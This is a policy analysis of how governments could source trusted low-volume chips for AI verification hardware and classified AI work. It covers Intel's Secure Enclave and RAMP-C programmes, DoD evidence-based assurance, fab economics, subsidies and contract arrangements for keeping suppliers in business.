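Even making compound semiconductors doesn't guarantee a fab's survival. The fab at Newton Aycliffe made military products that had no secure domestic substitute, but it still got into trouble when it lost commercial work.

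### Which of these advantages would AI hardware have?

**Older equipment.** A fab that doesn't adopt new processes can use the same machines for decades. Its older processes would suit a chip that stores keys, detects tampering or compares two short strings of numbers, but not every chip in a network recorder. A circuit's area grows roughly with the square of the node's nominal size, so a chip that takes up 100 square millimetres at 28 nanometres would need about 1,000 at 90 nanometres, which is more than a single exposure can print, and over 15,000 at 350 nanometres. A small security block that takes up 5 square millimetres at 28 nanometres would need about 50 at 90 nanometres, which would still fit easily. None of these fabs could make an accelerator.

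A nuclear weapon or satellite may need the same chip for decades, so its owner can keep ordering an old design. Accelerators, however, change every year or two, and recorders have to keep up with faster networks. A chip that only compares hashes or protects a key could stay the same for longer, because its work doesn't depend much on which accelerator the prover uses.

Radiation may cause an ordinary chip to fail in a satellite, and the buyer can show this by testing the chip in a radiation beam. AI verification has no equivalent physical requirement. A commercial foundry could make the same circuit as a trusted fab, and both chips would pass the same tests. Officials under pressure to save money would be tempted to buy the commercial chip, much as DoD programmes obtained waivers from the trusted-supplier rule. A treaty could require chips to come from specified trusted fabs, but governments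 would have to keep enforcing that requirement after the first order.

**Customers who accept high prices.** An expensive chip is affordable if it accounts for a small part of a system's cost. Recorders meet this condition because even at $38,000 each, the earlier estimate for three separate designs, a recorder would cost about 0.5% as much as the 250 accelerators it monitors. Special accelerators don't meet it if they have to replace the commercial fleet, because each would compete with a cheaper, faster chip. A government might still pay for a few thousand for classified work, but it would have to find an advanced fab to make them.

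Simple verification chips therefore have most of these advantages, but they wouldn't provide enough work to keep a fab open. A verifier would do better to share a fab that a government already supports for weapons or satellites.

That could work well for chips that only one side has to trust, but badly for chips that both must trust. A government would be very reluctant to let a rival's inspectors into a building where it also makes parts for nuclear weapons. For a shared chip, the parties might need a separate production line, or a commercial fab with an old process and no military secrets.

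## Can a commercial fab make sensitive chips under government safeguards?

A commercial fab can make sensitive chips if the government ordering them is the only party that has to trust them. GlobalFoundries already does this at 12 nanometres in its Malta fab, which mainly serves ordinary customers. Intel has made prototypes of defence chips on its newest process, but no public source shows that full production has begun. Nor does any public source show that anyone has made an AI accelerator this way.

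The DoD can use a commercial fab in two ways. It can pay for a protected production flow, in which the fab handles sensitive orders under extra security. Or it can let the fab work more or less as usual and judge each chip by data on its design, manufacture and testing.

### Prototypes on Intel's newest process

In autumn 2021 the DoD started a programme called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C). It aimed to show that the DoD could use the newest chip technology securely without depending on a closed, secure fab (Albon 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). Intel was to be the foundry, using its 18A process.

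The programme had three phases. Intel first developed the process and the design tools and ready-made circuit blocks that customers need to design chips for it. It then signed up commercial and defence customers. In the last phase, which the DoD awarded in April 2024, defence companies finished their designs, and Intel supported the manufacture and testing of early prototypes. Intel (2026) announced on 28 July that the programme was complete.

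ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips* names two of the defence customers, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems. RAMP-C also paid Nvidia and other companies to run test chips, according to *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot* (James, 2026). Test chips usually carry sample circuits that show how well a manufacturing process works, so the payment doesn't mean that Nvidia made an accelerator for the DoD.

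The programme took nearly five years to produce tested prototypes, presumably in part because Intel was still developing 18A when it began. A new customer could start with the existing tools. But a working prototype doesn't show how many chips on each wafer will work in regular production, or whether the fab can keep sensitive orders secure month after month while also filling commercial ones.

### What Secure Enclave adds

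The Secure Enclave programme is supposed to take these chips into production. Albon describes its goal as an end-to-end production capability for the military's advanced chips. The DoD manages the programme with the Commerce Department, which funds it.

Little is public about what Intel will keep separate for sensitive chips. TweakTown, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a designated area within Intel's factory. Fortune (2024) reports that the programme covers several states and includes a factory in Arizona, and Albon says the money will go towards improving commercial fabs. There appears to be no public information on whether sensitive wafers will have their own machines.

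Separate machines would be the easiest to guard but very expensive, because a wafer passes through many kinds of machine and small orders would leave most of them idle. Intel could instead run the wafers through shared machines under supervision, and restrict access to the design files, masks, test results and keys. Sensitive orders would then benefit from fixes Intel's engineers made for its other products.

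Published figures for the programme's cost range from $3 billion to $3.5 billion. The original plan was for the Pentagon to pay $2.5 billion and the Commerce Department $1 billion. The Pentagon withdrew in February 2024, and Congress made Commerce pay the full cost from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip making. Fortune still reported up to $3.5 billion that September. Three days later, Intel (2024) announced an award of up to $3 billion, and in August 2025 Intel (2025) gave the figure as $3.2 billion.

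These figures are compatible if $3.5 billion was the budget for the whole programme and the other two were awards to Intel. Albon calls the 2024 award the first task order, so the extra $200 million might have come from a later one. The remaining $300 million might cover the government's own costs or future work, but no public source confirms either explanation.

At the earlier price of $20,000 a wafer, $3.2 billion would buy 160,000 wafers, which the NSA's old fab would have taken 13 years to start. The DoD is unlikely to need nearly that many, so most of the money is probably for buildings, equipment and security. Fortune reports that, to pay for Secure Enclave, the Commerce Department cancelled a planned research programme and had to reject an application for a $4 billion project in Silicon Valley.

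### Has production begun?

Intel's financial filings give a rough idea of progress. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports that when the US government bought its stake, the company put 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released as it received money for Secure Enclave. Ten months later, on 27 June 2026, 143 million were still in escrow, according to a later filing. If the releases are proportional to the payments, Intel had received about a tenth of the $3.2 billion, or roughly $320 million.

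Intel released 13 million of those shares in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the payments would last until about the end of 2031. Evertiq's *US government to invest $3.5 billion in Intel military tech?* reported that the funding would be spread over three years, so either the payments will speed up or the programme is behind schedule.

Intel receives this money for its performance under the programme, so it must have done some of the work, but that work could be installing equipment or improving security rather than making chips. In its July 2026 announcement, Intel described production under Secure Enclave as the next step for RAMP-C customers, but the programme is secretive enough that production could have started without an announcement.

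Fortune reported in 2024 that it was unclear which chips Intel would make for the Pentagon. Intel is reportedly making an AI chip for Microsoft on its 18A process. That would be ordinary commercial work, but it would show the Pentagon whether 18A is suitable for AI chips.

An accelerator for classified work would also need packaging and memory. Intel has worked with the DoD on advanced packaging and says Secure Enclave builds on that work. The high-bandwidth memory would probably have to come from another company, outside the protected flow, so the DoD would need some other reason to trust it.

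### What counts as evidence, and who judges it

Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, or MQA, is the DoD's version of evidence-based assurance. ExecutiveGov describes it as a data-centric way to gain more confidence in a component's integrity. Public descriptions say little about which data a supplier has to provide, but useful data would cover each stage at which somebody could change the chip:

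- proof that the layout does the same thing as the approved design
- a comparison of the masks with the layout
- the fab's records of what happened to each wafer
- the results of electrical tests
- images of a few finished chips that a laboratory has taken apart

The last item will be especially hard to get for 18A. This process puts the power wiring on the back of the chip, where it would probably block infrared imaging. It also uses the newest type of transistor, which no published teardown research covers.

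The DoD programme that buys the chip decides whether the evidence is good enough. According to DoD slides published by NIST (2023), programmes should weigh the risks, using trusted suppliers when available and other methods when not. The NSA is supposed to analyse the threats, and DoD laboratories support the work. DoD's *DoDI 5200.44* (2024) requires the level of assurance to match the importance of the system and of the component's function in it.

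With accreditation, DMEA assesses a supplier and every programme can rely on the result. MQA could require a new assessment for each chip, which is a lot of work for a programme that needs only a few hundred. But it could also let the DoD buy from companies that would never apply for accreditation. That matters because, according to the National Academies, leading chip companies don't seek the DoD's business and sometimes avoid it.

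### The 2023 review

Congress gave the DoD until January 2021 to set standards for buying chips this way. In 2022 the DoD Inspector General found that the department had missed the deadline and was still writing the standards for custom chips. The Inspector General recommended that the DoD either identify the resources the NSA would need to analyse threats or give the job to another organisation. By 2024 the DoD was three years behind. The National Academies attribute the delay partly to the pandemic and partly to the difficulty of developing and staffing a new process.

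Some members of Congress thought the DoD was making the change harder than necessary by demanding proof that MQA was at least as safe as accreditation. A congressional committee, quoted in the Air Force report, worried that this requirement was an "insurmountable hurdle" because it is fundamentally difficult to prove that any security model works.

Congress therefore asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to arrange an independent review. Her panel of 27 experts reported in August 2023 that both approaches can reduce the risks of buying from commercial suppliers. Coleman said people had set up a "false dichotomy" between them (Aviation Today, 2023). The panel wanted the DoD to invest more in MQA and to create a standards board with the NSA, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

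The panel proposed adding different safeguards to ordinary commercial production, depending on the chip. The last column of the table applies the panel's scheme to AI hardware.

| Type of chip | Safeguard | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs extra protection against changes | MQA | Guarantee processor with a published design |
| Classified | Trusted Foundry | Accelerator with a secret design |
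| Export-controlled | Export rules | Accelerator that the US won't sell to some countries |

Some chips would need more than one safeguard, but a chip can process secrets without having a secret design. A government could run classified AI work on an accelerator with an ordinary commercial design, as long as nobody had tampered with the chip and the building was secure. The government would then care more about the chip's integrity than about hiding its design, so MQA might be enough.

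### What changed in 2025

In June 2025 the Department of Defense issued Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, which sets out policy, responsibilities and procedures for getting trusted chips. ObjectSecurity says programmes now need documented evidence about their chips throughout the chips' lives, but it sells software for complying with the instruction, so it has a commercial reason to make the rules sound demanding.

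The instruction came more than four years after the 2021 deadline and may not cover everything Congress asked for. It is based on a 2016 law, whereas the deadline came from the defence act for the 2020 fiscal year.

The rule on accredited suppliers still applies. The chip company Rambus reports that new NSA guidance starts from that rule and adds ways to handle risks that accreditation doesn't cover. So far, then, evidence mostly supplements accreditation.

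### Why not build a separate defence fab?

If the DoD built its own advanced fab, it wouldn't have to rely on a commercial company's security or evidence. But the fab would make too few wafers to spread its cost over. A leading-edge fab costs about $20 billion. If it made 12,000 wafers a year, the NSA fab's rate, for ten years, that would be about $167,000 a wafer before paying for staff or materials. TSMC sells finished 3-nanometre wafers for about $20,000. A smaller fab would cost less in total, but it would still need at least one of every machine.

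The DoD would also have to keep developing new processes or license them from a company. Commercial demand now drives most chip research, so a fab that served only the DoD would lack the income and experience that other fabs get from making millions of ordinary chips. It would probably be out of date within a few years, as the NSA's was. The DoD wants access to advanced technology as well as security, so building such a fab would defeat the purpose.

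The National Academies conclude that the DoD must rely on commercial firms for the newest chips and change its security rules to suit them. They recommend using foundries' ordinary design kits (the files that describe what a process can make) instead of a separate military standard wherever possible. They would also let programme managers buy chips without further review once a good system for judging evidence exists. William LaPlante, then the DoD's head of acquisition, said in 2023 that access to the commercial supply chain was essential but carried inherent risks.

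The DoD is already accepting a different commercial risk, because Secure Enclave depends on Intel's success as a business, and Intel's foundry still has few outside customers. But a separate fab wouldn't remove this risk if the DoD had to license the fab's processes from Intel.

### When a commercial maker's evidence isn't enough

A buyer who expects an attack by another state might reasonably reject a commercial fab, even one under government safeguards. The chip maker produces much of the evidence itself, and a hostile government could recruit the employee who keeps the records. The fab also takes measurements mainly to catch accidents. These tend to produce unusual readings, but an attacker who knows what the fab measures can look for a change that keeps the readings normal.

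The word "quantifiable" can also mislead. An MQA score could reasonably measure how thoroughly somebody checked a chip, but not how likely the chip is to be free of Trojans. A fab can estimate its defect rate from the millions of chips it has already made, but nobody has a comparable record of Trojans.

Evidence about the chip is even less useful for confidentiality. If an employee copies a secret design, the finished chips are unchanged, so no test on them will reveal the theft. This is a good reason to keep a protected flow for classified designs, as the panel proposed.

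Combining evidence with accreditation would make an attack harder, because the attacker would have to get past the clearances and also fool a government laboratory that had picked its own samples. This seems practical for a small security chip. But no laboratory is publicly known to be able to check a whole accelerator, so for accelerators the DoD would have to rely mostly on the protected flow.

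### Could a foreign verifier use either route?

Intel says allied governments could use RAMP-C and Secure Enclave as a model, which presumably means setting up similar programmes of their own. An ally without an advanced fab might be able to get chips from the US through Secure Enclave, but it would have to take the US government's word for their integrity.

That wouldn't satisfy a rival, and letting Chinese inspectors into the protected flow could be illegal under current rules. US export controls can apply to technical information as well as goods, and the National Academies note that this includes information given to people who aren't permanent residents. The CHIPS Act separately restricts Intel's joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign entities. An agreement between the two countries would need export licences or rule changes before inspectors could see much of the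 process.

Evidence is easier to share than access to a fab, but a rival couldn't simply adopt MQA, because the DoD collects the evidence for its own use and the NSA helps to define the threats. China would have no reason to trust the NSA's judgement about which attacks to look for. Its inspectors would need to choose the samples, examine them in their own laboratory and help to set the pass mark. They would probably want a higher one than a DoD programme would, because the DoD accepts some risk in return for a better chip. A rival gains nothing from a faster American chip and could lose a lot if the chip falsely reported compliance.

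A shared evidence scheme therefore looks most realistic for a simple, published design on an older process. If the devices are cross-checked, the US could use either route for its own chips without China's approval.

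## How can a government keep a low-volume supplier in business?

The cheapest way to keep a low-volume supplier in business is usually to let commercial customers pay for most of the factory and to sign a long contract for the government's own small share. The contract should also settle what happens if either side wants to leave. For the simplest AI verification chips, the government may not need the supplier to survive, because it could buy a lifetime's supply at the start.

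### Why a fab can't sit idle

A government can't buy a fab, make one batch of chips and then shut it down until more are needed. The machines' pumps, seals and vacuum chambers deteriorate without regular use, and some of the chemicals expire within months. Even an idle fab is expensive, because the air filters have to keep running to keep dust out.

An idle fab would also lose its staff. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025), a review of federal chip subsidies, cites an industry estimate that over half of the new American chip jobs expected by 2030 could go unfilled. The fab's engineers would have little trouble finding other work, and their replacements would take time to train.

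Machines drift, so engineers constantly measure wafers and adjust the settings. After a long stop, they would have to run test wafers until the process gave the same results as before. This is a particular problem for verifiable chips, because inspectors would have approved the old process, and chips from the restarted line might not match the inspectors' reference samples.

A small, steady flow of wafers should preserve skills and process control better than one large order every few years, though nobody appears to have published measurements of how fast an idle fab deteriorates.

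### What empty capacity costs

Suppose an older fab has fixed costs of $400 million a year for staff, maintenance, buildings and replacement machines. If it makes 5,000 wafers a year, all for the government, each one costs $80,000 before materials. That is about 18 times the price given earlier for a 28-nanometre wafer.

With 600 working recorder chips on a wafer, each chip would cost about $133 if the fab filled all 5,000 wafers with them. Those wafers would hold three million chips, but 4,000 recorders need only seven wafers. If the fab made nothing else that year, each recorder chip would cost $100,000.

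Commercial customers can bring the government's bill down. Suppose they pay for their own materials plus $3,500 a wafer towards the fixed costs, and the fab already has enough machines for the extra work. If they order *m* wafers, the government's cost per wafer, before materials, is

($400 million − $3,500 × *m*) / 5,000

| Commercial wafers a year | Fixed costs left for the government | Cost per government wafer |
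|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | $80,000 |
| 40,000 | $260 million | $52,000 |
| 80,000 | $120 million | $24,000 |
| 100,000 | $50 million | $10,000 |

The government then depends on customers it doesn't control. If commercial orders fell from 100,000 wafers to 80,000, the government's cost per wafer would more than double. The British government faced a severe version of this problem at Newton Aycliffe.

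A dedicated fab might still be affordable if enough AI hardware depended on it. A cost of $400 million a year, spread over a million accelerators, is $400 a year for each, or roughly 1% of the price of a new one. That would pay for an older fab, but not one that could make the accelerators.

### Who takes the risk

Governments have several ways to pay for capacity or secure access to it.

| Instrument | Who bears most of the risk | How it can fail |
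|---|---|---|
| Minimum purchase or reserved capacity | Government, up to the agreed sum | The supplier declines to renew |
| Cost-plus contract | Government | The supplier has little reason to control costs |
| Government fab with a private operator | Government | Lawmakers stop paying for upgrades |
| Subsidy with access conditions | Company until it gets paid, then government | The conditions expire, or officials drop them |
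| Equity stake | Government and other shareholders | Owning shares brings no right to chips |
| Priority order | Commercial customers whose orders wait | No suitable fab exists |
| Defense Production Act loan or purchase commitment | Government | The money or the legal authority runs out |

Under a minimum-purchase contract, the government pays an agreed sum even if it orders fewer chips than expected. This suits a fab that is short of work. In the example with 100,000 commercial wafers, a guarantee of $50 million a year would cover the remaining fixed costs. A contract that only sets a high spending limit is much less useful to the supplier, because the government doesn't have to spend the money.

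Reserving capacity suits a fab that is already full. At the profit assumed earlier, keeping room for 250 leading-edge wafers would cost about $3 million a year, and the buyer would also pay for any wafers it used.

A government can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) commits £150 million to buying new chips for running AI models, followed by £250 million for other specialised hardware. The chip company normally bears the development risk under such a deal, because it gets paid only if its product works. The combined £400 million is roughly the cost of designing one leading-edge chip, so such a promise would probably have to be larger, or attract other customers, to pay for a new verifiable accelerator.

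Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the supplier's costs and adds a profit. Companies are more likely to accept an unusual order on these terms, because they can't lose much if it proves difficult. But if the profit is a percentage of the cost, the supplier earns more by spending more. At 10%, it makes $10 on a chip that costs $100 and $20 on one that costs $200.

A government can also own the fab and hire a company to run it, as the US does at Sandia. It can then replace the operator without moving the machines, though it may lose staff and process licences. The National Academies advise against a fab that serves only the DoD but are more open to a public-private corporation that would coordinate subsidies for commercial fabs.

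### Subsidies with conditions

By July 2025 the US Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies $30.9 billion in grants under the CHIPS programme, not counting Secure Enclave. The grants and loans typically covered about 14% of a project's expected capital cost. GAO reports that some applicants agreed to give the DoD priority access to critical technologies.

The companies normally spend their own money first, and Commerce pays after they prove they have reached a milestone. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes three dates. A company loses nothing if it misses the expected completion date, but it loses the payment if it misses the due date. If it misses the final date for the whole project, Commerce can demand earlier payments back. Commerce can also change the dates, and it agreed to move all three for one company, whose two projects will now finish two years later than planned.

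Commerce also negotiated profit-sharing for 27 of the first 40 projects. Companies can get bigger subsidies by predicting low profits, so these agreements require them to hand over part of any profit above a threshold. Commerce set the thresholds well above the companies' forecasts, so it doesn't expect to collect much.

These subsidies mainly help a company build or modernise a fab, and the company may still lose money running it. The Daily Upside reports that Intel's foundry lost $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, equal to three-quarters of the Secure Enclave award. A verifier who relied on a CHIPS-style subsidy would need a separate contract that guaranteed production, set prices and let inspectors in.

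### The US stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. Intel said the money would come from $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and the $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave. Intel had already won this money, so President Trump could say that the US had paid nothing for the shares.

The government's stake in Intel comes with no board seat and no special right to information, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel still has to meet its Secure Enclave obligations, but those come from that programme, not the shares.

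The government gave up some of its existing leverage in the deal. In exchange for the shares, Commerce removed the remaining milestones for Intel's six subsidised projects, according to GAO. Commerce then treated all six as complete because Intel had already spent enough on them. The government also gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants or share Intel's profits.

The deal does discourage Intel from selling its foundry. If Intel's stake in the business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 5% of Intel's shares at $20 each. This would be expensive for the other shareholders if the market price were much higher. But the government couldn't use this option if Intel kept the foundry and stopped developing new processes, as GlobalFoundries did in 2018.

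Court papers from a shareholder lawsuit, described in Stan (2026), *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, show that the government pushed Intel hard. A Commerce lawyer told the company not to think of the talks as a negotiation. The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but warned of consequences he couldn't predict. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

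Pressure like this might get a government what it wants once, but it could make other companies wary of depending on that government. The stake also gives officials a reason to favour Intel. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, argues that such investments put competitors at a disadvantage, even if they are more promising. That would be a problem for a government that needed one of them as a second source.

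### Powers under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president put defence orders ahead of commercial ones and pay companies to produce more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before issuing a priority order the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

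A priority order could get a small batch of chips into a busy American fab. It wouldn't help a supplier that is short of work, and it probably couldn't make a company show its process to foreign inspectors. An accelerator for classified military work would clearly count as national defence, but it is less obvious that a recorder built to let a rival check American data centres would count.

The act also allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. A purchase commitment is probably the most useful of these for a new supplier, because the company can borrow against it. Purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies worth more than $50 million for one shortage need an act of Congress unless the president waives the rule, which presidents have done fairly regularly. Designing even a simple chip, estimated earlier at $51 million, would slightly exceed that limit.

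The president can usually give this money only to businesses in the US or Canada, and sometimes in Australia or the UK, so a fab in Taiwan or Japan wouldn't qualify. The act doesn't explicitly authorise buying shares, but in 2025 the DoD used it to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company.

These powers also need regular renewal. Most of them lapsed in October and November 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The government was still using at least some of the powers on 8 October, when it announced up to $150 million from the act for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved in April would extend the powers to 2031, but would limit priority orders to declared emergencies and most subsidies to one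 year at a time. A one-year subsidy would give little security to a fab that has fixed costs every year.

The refinery programme also shows that money can't add capacity quickly. In CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, an energy analyst says that American refineries have no spare capacity and that restarting a closed unit takes months. A chip fab that is already full can't quickly raise output either, and GAO says that a new fab can take two to five years to start operating.

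### How each side can exploit the other

A government can choose between suppliers before it signs a contract, but afterwards it has paid for a design and masks that work only with one company's process. If moving the design would cost $20 million, the supplier could raise its total price by nearly that much and leaving would still cost the government more. This gives the supplier of a seven-wafer order worth about $30,000 far more bargaining power than its share of the work would suggest.

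The supplier also takes a risk. Suppose it spends $30 million on secure rooms and equipment that only the government needs, and expects to recover $6 million a year for five years. If the government cancels after two years, the supplier loses $18 million. A sensible company would anticipate this risk and ask for the money in advance, charge more or refuse to invest.

The government could pay for the special equipment and own it. Alternatively, the contract could let the government cancel if it pays whatever costs the supplier hasn't yet recovered, which in this case would start at $30 million and fall by $6 million a year.

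Long contracts help both the government and the supplier plan. The National Academies recommend that public-private chip partnerships receive stable funding for five to ten years, with annual reviews. A supply contract could run for a similar period. It would need a formula for adjusting prices, since neither side can predict the cost of materials or energy ten years ahead.

Cost audits limit overcharging, but the auditor needs an agreed way to divide shared costs. If the government orders 5,000 of 105,000 wafers, its share of $400 million in shared costs is about $19 million by wafer count. If its unusual orders take up 15% of the engineers' time, its share by time is $60 million. Either method is defensible, so the two sides should choose one before signing. GAO describes one company that sells chips to the DoD at a set mark-up over the cost of each unit. Commerce and the DoD plan to check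 that any savings from the company's subsidised improvements lead to lower prices.

### Preparing for a supplier to leave

A contract can require a supplier to give notice before it closes a production line. The notice period and the government's stock of chips together need to last until a replacement is ready. Suppose a replacement takes three years, the supplier gives one year's notice, and 5% of 4,000 recorders fail each year. The government would need 400 spare chips for the other two years, which is less than one wafer's worth.

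The government could also obtain a licence to the process, so that another fab could use it if the supplier left. The new fab would need similar machines and help from engineers who had run the process, as well as written instructions, so the licence should include training while the original line is still running. GAO notes that Commerce may now ask companies for intellectual-property licences in return for research awards, although it may ask for shares or royalties instead.

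Instead of copying the process, engineers can adapt the design to another fab, which is known as porting. They can reuse much of the code that describes the circuit, but they have to redo the layout and replace any blocks that belong to the first foundry. Commerce has paid one subsidised company $32.1 million for this kind of work. Designers of a verification chip could make porting cheaper by avoiding unusual features of one foundry's process. Inspectors would still have to examine the new layout and chips from the new fab.

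A second source protects best if it makes chips regularly, because a company that has only signed a contract may find problems when it first tries to fill an order. The government could give the second fab a fifth of the work, but it would have to pay for another port of the design, another inspection and another set of masks. For recorders, these would cost far more than the wafers.

Cross-checking doesn't automatically provide a second source. If each recorder contains different chips from three suppliers and one supplier leaves, replacing its chip with one from the other two would make the checks less independent. Each supplier therefore needs its own spares or backup fab.

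### When to buy a lifetime's supply

A lifetime purchase suits a simple chip whose job won't change much. At the same failure rate, 4,000 recorders would need 2,000 spares over ten years. Another 300 chips for destructive inspection would bring the order to 6,300, or 11 wafers instead of seven. The extra chips would cost less than $50,000 to make and package.

If someone finds a flaw in the design after the production line has closed, every spare will have it. The government could reduce this risk by testing the design on FPGAs first, and by keeping the design files and a licence to make a corrected version. It would also have to guard the spares, because an attacker might find it easier to swap a chip in a warehouse than in a fab.

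Accelerators are much less suitable for storage because they become outdated quickly. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years, an accelerator stored for six years would have an eighth of the computing power of a new one at the same price. A government would do better to buy accelerators for classified work in each new generation, with enough spares to last until the next.

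Accelerators used to rerun work are a partial exception. If the verifier needs the same chips as the prover, it should buy them while they are still on sale and keep enough spares to last as long as the prover uses them. A working software emulator would make this unnecessary. NDIA's *Trusted Microelectronics Joint Working Group* (2017), a report from a US defence industry association, recommends planning for long-term supply at the first purchase, because commercial chips go out of production much sooner than defence systems do.

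Stockpiles protect the buyer but do little to keep the supplier in business. RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article about critical minerals, argues that stockpiling gives producers no long-term reason to build capacity. A lifetime chip order has the same problem, because the supplier is paid once and then loses the customer. To keep the supplier as well, the government could order a batch every year and store some of it.

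### Sharing the order with other governments

Allied governments could share the cost of a design. If five governments each needed 4,000 identical recorder chips, the $51 million design would cost each about $10 million. But the whole order would still be only about 35 wafers, so it would hardly help keep a fab open.

A fab needs a much larger group of customers. NDIA suggests combining defence orders with those of other industries that care about secure hardware, such as utilities, transport, medical devices and finance. This would probably work better than the DoD's own attempts to pool orders if the customers wanted the same chip, or at least the same manufacturing process and security checks.

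Secrecy makes sharing harder. The National Academies cite a study that found that US arms-export rules were a significant obstacle for foreign members of chip partnerships. The Academies recommend opening partnerships to foreign members and sharing the results with them. That is realistic for a published recorder design, but governments would be much less willing to share the design of a chip for classified work.

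Allies would also have to decide who gets chips first in a shortage. If the only fab were in the United States, the US government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of its allies' orders. An allied buyer could protect itself by keeping its spares at home or by insisting on a second fab in another country. The UK government says that it won't try to copy every part of the global supply chain, but that some defence uses need technology under national control.

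Rival states could instead give an international body the contract for a shared, simple chip. The body could own the design and masks, arrange inspections and distribute the finished chips. It would need a fab open to both sides' inspectors and a rule for approving urgent corrections. Without that rule, one rival might block the correction of a flaw it could exploit. Members could also threaten to withhold their contributions. Collecting the money for the design and the lifetime supply before production starts would remove much of that leverage.
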